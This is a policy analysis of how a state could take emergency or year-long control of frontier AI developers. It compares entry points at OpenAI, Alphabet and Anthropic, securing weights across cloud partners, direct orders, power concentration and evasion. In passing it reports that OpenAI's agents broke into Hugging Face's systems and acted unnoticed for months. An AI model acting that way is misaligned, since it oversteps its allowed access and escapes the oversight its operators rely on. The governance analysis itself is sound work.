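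| Ease of handing control back | OpCo or several companies, because the Foundation keeps its board | The top, because lifting the order restores the founders' votes | Anthropic PBC, because the Trust and the founders can elect a new board when the order ends |
| Best choice in a short emergency | Several companies | The top, perhaps with Google LLC | Anthropic PBC, with the votes above it suspended |

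Entry at the OpenAI Foundation has the broadest formal reach, but it would be the hardest to undo. Once the government had replaced the directors with its own nominees, the Foundation has no shareholders who could vote the old directors back in. The nominees would have to choose their own successors, and critics would reasonably question whether government control had ended.

The choice for Alphabet depends heavily on how important it is to avoid taking over businesses the state doesn't need to control. Entry at the top does well on reach, speed and handing back control, but it puts the state in charge of the world's main search engine. Someone who cared most about avoiding that would reject every kind of entry at Alphabet and try direct orders first.

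The OpenAI column is the least certain. If OpenAI's planned share offering reveals that one company holds the weights and employs the engineers, entry at that company alone would become the better choice.

### Forty-eight hours

Suppose the state has 48 hours to stop a training run, secure every copy of the weights and keep existing customer services running. Securing the weights conflicts with serving customers, because copies must keep running on machines that thousands of people can reach. The state would have to find each of those copies and prevent anyone from moving or duplicating it while it runs. Securing only the unfinished model would be much easier, since it probably exists only on the developer's systems and the computers used to train it.

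Stopping the training run is probably the simplest part. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But OpenAI's own managers made that decision, and staff might respond more slowly to an official they had just met.

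| Group | Companies to enter | Others that need an order | Likely first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group, OpCo and any sister company with a copy or engineers | Microsoft, Amazon and the operators of the training data centres | The official overlooks a subsidiary that has a copy |
| Alphabet | Alphabet and Google LLC | Customers that run Gemini in their own buildings, Apple if it has a copy, and the London researchers' employer, through Britain | Officials cannot check the customers' copies in time |
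| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC, with the Trust's and founders' votes suspended | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and any other company that rents it computers | An order to secure the copies interrupts the service |

Amazon is on OpenAI's list because its Bedrock service offers OpenAI's closed models as well as Anthropic's. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sets out data rules for both. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* confirms that developers can't access the accounts that hold Amazon's copies, so OpenAI's engineers probably couldn't tell an official how many copies there are. Within OpenAI's own group, the order could cover any company that OpenAI Group controls and that stores the weights, so it wouldn't have to name them all. But the official would still have to find the engineers who could lock down each copy.

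At Alphabet, the official would have less trouble with suppliers, because Google runs many of its own data centres and can easily pay its bills. The model copies in customers' buildings would be harder to control. If Google has encrypted them so well that nobody can extract the weights, a list of their locations might be enough for the first two days. Otherwise, officials would have to visit or trust every customer, including any abroad. Nobody can control the Gemma weights that Google has already published, so the plan should leave them out.

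Anthropic's models run in more places than the names of its cloud partners suggest. Amazon also offers Claude Fable 5.1 in GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for American government work (AWS, 2026). *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (Virtualization Review, 2026) explains that Microsoft's customers can sign in and pay for Claude with their existing accounts. Even if Anthropic operates that model itself, those customers can't reach it unless Microsoft's systems keep working. Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing (The State of AI). If the training run were on those machines, the backup plan of cutting the power would depend on SpaceX, which owns a rival developer.

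A government would need to give some companies orders in more than one emergency. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, are on the lists for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could save hours by agreeing on procedures with the big cloud companies now, before it knows which developer will cause trouble.

### Would direct orders be enough?

Most of the outside companies on these lists would keep their own managers. If a letter is enough for Amazon, it might be enough for Anthropic too, in which case the state would not need to take control of any company.

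There is good evidence for this objection. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter from the Commerce Department, received three days later, that ordered the company to end all access by foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, without anyone replacing a director or suspending a shareholder's vote.

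The government also got more than a shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with officials on a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocked the technique that had prompted the order. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and computing power for tests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

However, the order would have failed the third aim of the 48-hour task. Customers kept Anthropic's older models but lost the new ones for more than two weeks. Anthropic restored its own services on 1 July and said access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the order also barred foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

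Its legal basis is uncertain too, so a developer that fought such an order might win. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department probably relied on export rules, which let it impose a licence requirement on a company by letter. Those rules fit model weights best, but customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, and it is far from clear that remote use counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, presumably because its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

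A direct order is therefore probably the better way to withdraw a model when its developer will obey. It is less suitable for finding copies. The June order left the weights in place, and a government that wanted to secure them would have to trust the managers to say where they were. Managers may not know; OpenAI's engineers, for example, took until July to understand what its agents had been doing since May. Inspectors with full access to a developer's systems could deal with part of this problem without replacing anyone. Entry is worthwhile mainly when officials distrust the managers, or when the task requires hundreds of decisions that nobody can specify in advance.

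### A year of state management

If the state instead wants to run the developer for a year, improving its models and keeping its customers, the best choices change because speed matters much less and money, staff and the eventual return of control matter more.

At OpenAI, the official would have to run OpenAI Group as a whole, because it raises the group's money. Making new releases for a year would also require the cooperation of the Foundation's safety committee or a long legal fight. It would be better to enter at OpenAI Group with the Foundation's agreement and leave the Foundation's board in place, so that someone can take the company back.

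The state would struggle to justify controlling all of Alphabet for a year. Officials could take control of the parent company for the first days, then move DeepMind into a new company with its own staff, computers and accounts. Google would need a licence to keep using Gemini in its products. The state would then give Alphabet back and keep only the new company, much as the FDIC expects to restructure a bank group under a bridge company. DeepMind's managers negotiated for years over a looser separation without success. An official could impose terms, but engineers would still have to separate Gemini from Google's other products.

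Anthropic PBC is still the right company to enter at Anthropic, but the order would need more careful drafting. The trustees' terms would run out during the year, so the order should let them keep choosing their successors even while they cannot vote the Trust's share. It should also keep enough founders in Founder LLC for the controlling share to survive. Without these provisions, the official might have nobody to return the old powers to.

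Bills would also build up. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). The reported payments to SpaceX would add about $15 billion in one year. Cloud companies take orders in an emergency, but over a year the official has to renegotiate their supply contracts, and some of them sell rival models.

Customers may not wait a year either. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since their dispute a few months earlier. An industry analyst Roytburg quotes thinks foreign customers might drift to developers in their own countries, although he sees no real European alternative. The Pentagon had unusual reasons to leave, but its speed suggests that large customers can switch within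 months.

jhallard expects classified work to require security clearances, which would divide the workforce and make it harder for colleagues to talk to each other. Many researchers are foreigners on work visas and might not get clearance. Officials might not notice at first that the lab was declining, because they can see benchmark scores and completed checklists but not whether the lab will still be competitive in six months. A government might also struggle to organise itself. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it was unclear which of at least two FDIC departments would run its computers, according to American Banker's *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*. This happened even though the FDIC has decades of experience with failed banks, and no agency has comparable experience with frontier models.

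The Cairo Review expects Washington to avoid most of this by leaving the labs in private hands and treating them like defence contractors, with security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. This seems more practical than a year of state management if the government mainly wants to use the models. It would work less well if the government wanted to change who sets the company's goals.

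### Does a single entry point concentrate too much power?

Anyone who controls the top of an AI group may control what its models refuse to do and who can use them. A president, or a faction around the president, could use a takeover to help political allies or watch opponents.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) acknowledges a related problem with its own proposal for a joint public-private project led by the United States. Moving the largest training runs into that project would reduce the number of frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". It also expects more bureaucracy and less variety in how developers build models. Thierer, at the R Street Institute, makes a similar case against central control, while Ackerman thinks power is already dangerously concentrated in the hands of the companies' owners. Both can be right, because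 transferring all of a founder's power to one official doesn't disperse it.

Multiple point of entry divides power only if different people have to agree. If the same official runs OpenAI Group and OpCo, having two orders makes no practical difference. At Nexperia, a minister could veto decisions while a court's appointees ran the company. An American law could similarly let an official manage a developer but require a court's approval before any new military or police use. It could also leave existing checks in place. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, is worth keeping because it would hinder an official who wanted to release models quickly.

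Time limits are another common safeguard. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a body to watch for risks across the AI industry, and would guard against abuse by the state with oversight boards, limits on what officials may use information for, and powers that expire. That body would mostly collect reports, so an official who could run a company would need tighter limits. Germany's trusteeship over Rosneft's subsidiaries is a discouraging example, because it needed regular renewal but became open-ended. A time limit is stronger if the legislature, rather than the official's own ministry, has to renew it.

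The danger is greatest when the state can run a model. If it can only stop one, it has fewer ways to do harm, but it could still punish a company by using that power selectively. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply the June controls to other models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so it is hard to rule out politics as a factor. Published criteria that applied to every developer would reduce this risk for both orders and takeovers.

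### Would companies move assets out of reach?

If a company knows in advance where the state would take control, it can prepare. It could store the weights in a sister company, license them to a foreign partner or train its next model abroad. This is a bigger problem than it would be at a bank, where a regulator would probably notice if billions of dollars left a subsidiary. Copied weights are harder to notice because the originals stay in place.

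Entry at the top is the better defence against a group moving the weights between its companies, because any subsidiary that receives them still belongs to the parent. To avoid entry, the group would have to give a copy to someone it doesn't control, and could lose its most valuable asset. A plan to enter a single operating company is much easier to evade, because the group can move the weights to another subsidiary. The law could also apply to any company that holds a copy, rather than to a named company, so that a new holder would take on the same duty.

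Large training runs need data centres that take years to plan and build, so a company can't move its next run over a weekend, but it can move a finished model. In the extreme case, a founder who expected a takeover could publish the model's weights. The law could punish publication, but neither a penalty nor any entry strategy would restore control of the model.

Some of the displacement may be legal. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's influence over releases makes openly published models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* would respond by aligning rules between countries and linking them to export controls. This might work among allies, but China has little reason to join.

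The Financial Stability Board tells bank authorities not to commit publicly and irrevocably to one strategy, so that they are free to respond to the crisis they face. Applied to AI groups, the advice would also make evasion harder. Complete secrecy would be a mistake, because developers have to prepare and rehearse. Regulators could tell developers what they must be able to do, such as list every copy within six hours, without saying which company would receive the order.

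### Combining the strategies

The best choices in the 48-hour case all combine single and multiple entry. At Anthropic, the state would enter one company and send orders to several others. At Alphabet, it might enter the parent company while Britain entered a subsidiary, and it might later split the group. The Financial Stability Board accepts such combinations for banks, and they suit AI developers even better because so many model copies and computers belong to companies outside the group.

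The banks' experience also suggests that one group's plan may not suit another. *Resolution Plans and Resolution Strategies*, a study of the plans that the eight largest American banks filed from 2015 to 2017, argues that single entry, which almost all of them chose, may not be the most effective strategy overall. A government could make the same mistake by taking a plan written for Anthropic, where one company does most of the group's work, and applying it unchanged to Google.

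A combined plan has more steps that can fail, and Zhang points out that regulators barely used their existing plans in March 2023. If officials abandon most of the plan in a crisis, the parts they are most likely to keep are those useful under any strategy, such as the list of copies, the cloud companies' emergency contacts and a tested way to stop a training run.

The best order of steps also depends on the purpose of the takeover. In an emergency, the state should send the letters to cloud companies at the same moment as the official takes over the developer, because even an hour's warning could be enough time to copy a model. If the state plans to manage the company for a year, it could start with inspectors and direct orders, and take over only if those failed. This would give the company time to resist, but it might also make the takeover unnecessary.

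The Board asks bank authorities to decide in advance which functions they must preserve even if the preferred strategy fails. For the 48-hour task, a government would have to rank its three aims. If it feared that the weights were about to leak, it might accept a day without service. If hospitals and power companies depended on the model, it might keep the service running and accept that some copies would remain unchecked over the weekend. The official needs that ranking before the first order goes out, because the engineers need different instructions for locking down the copies than for keeping them in service.
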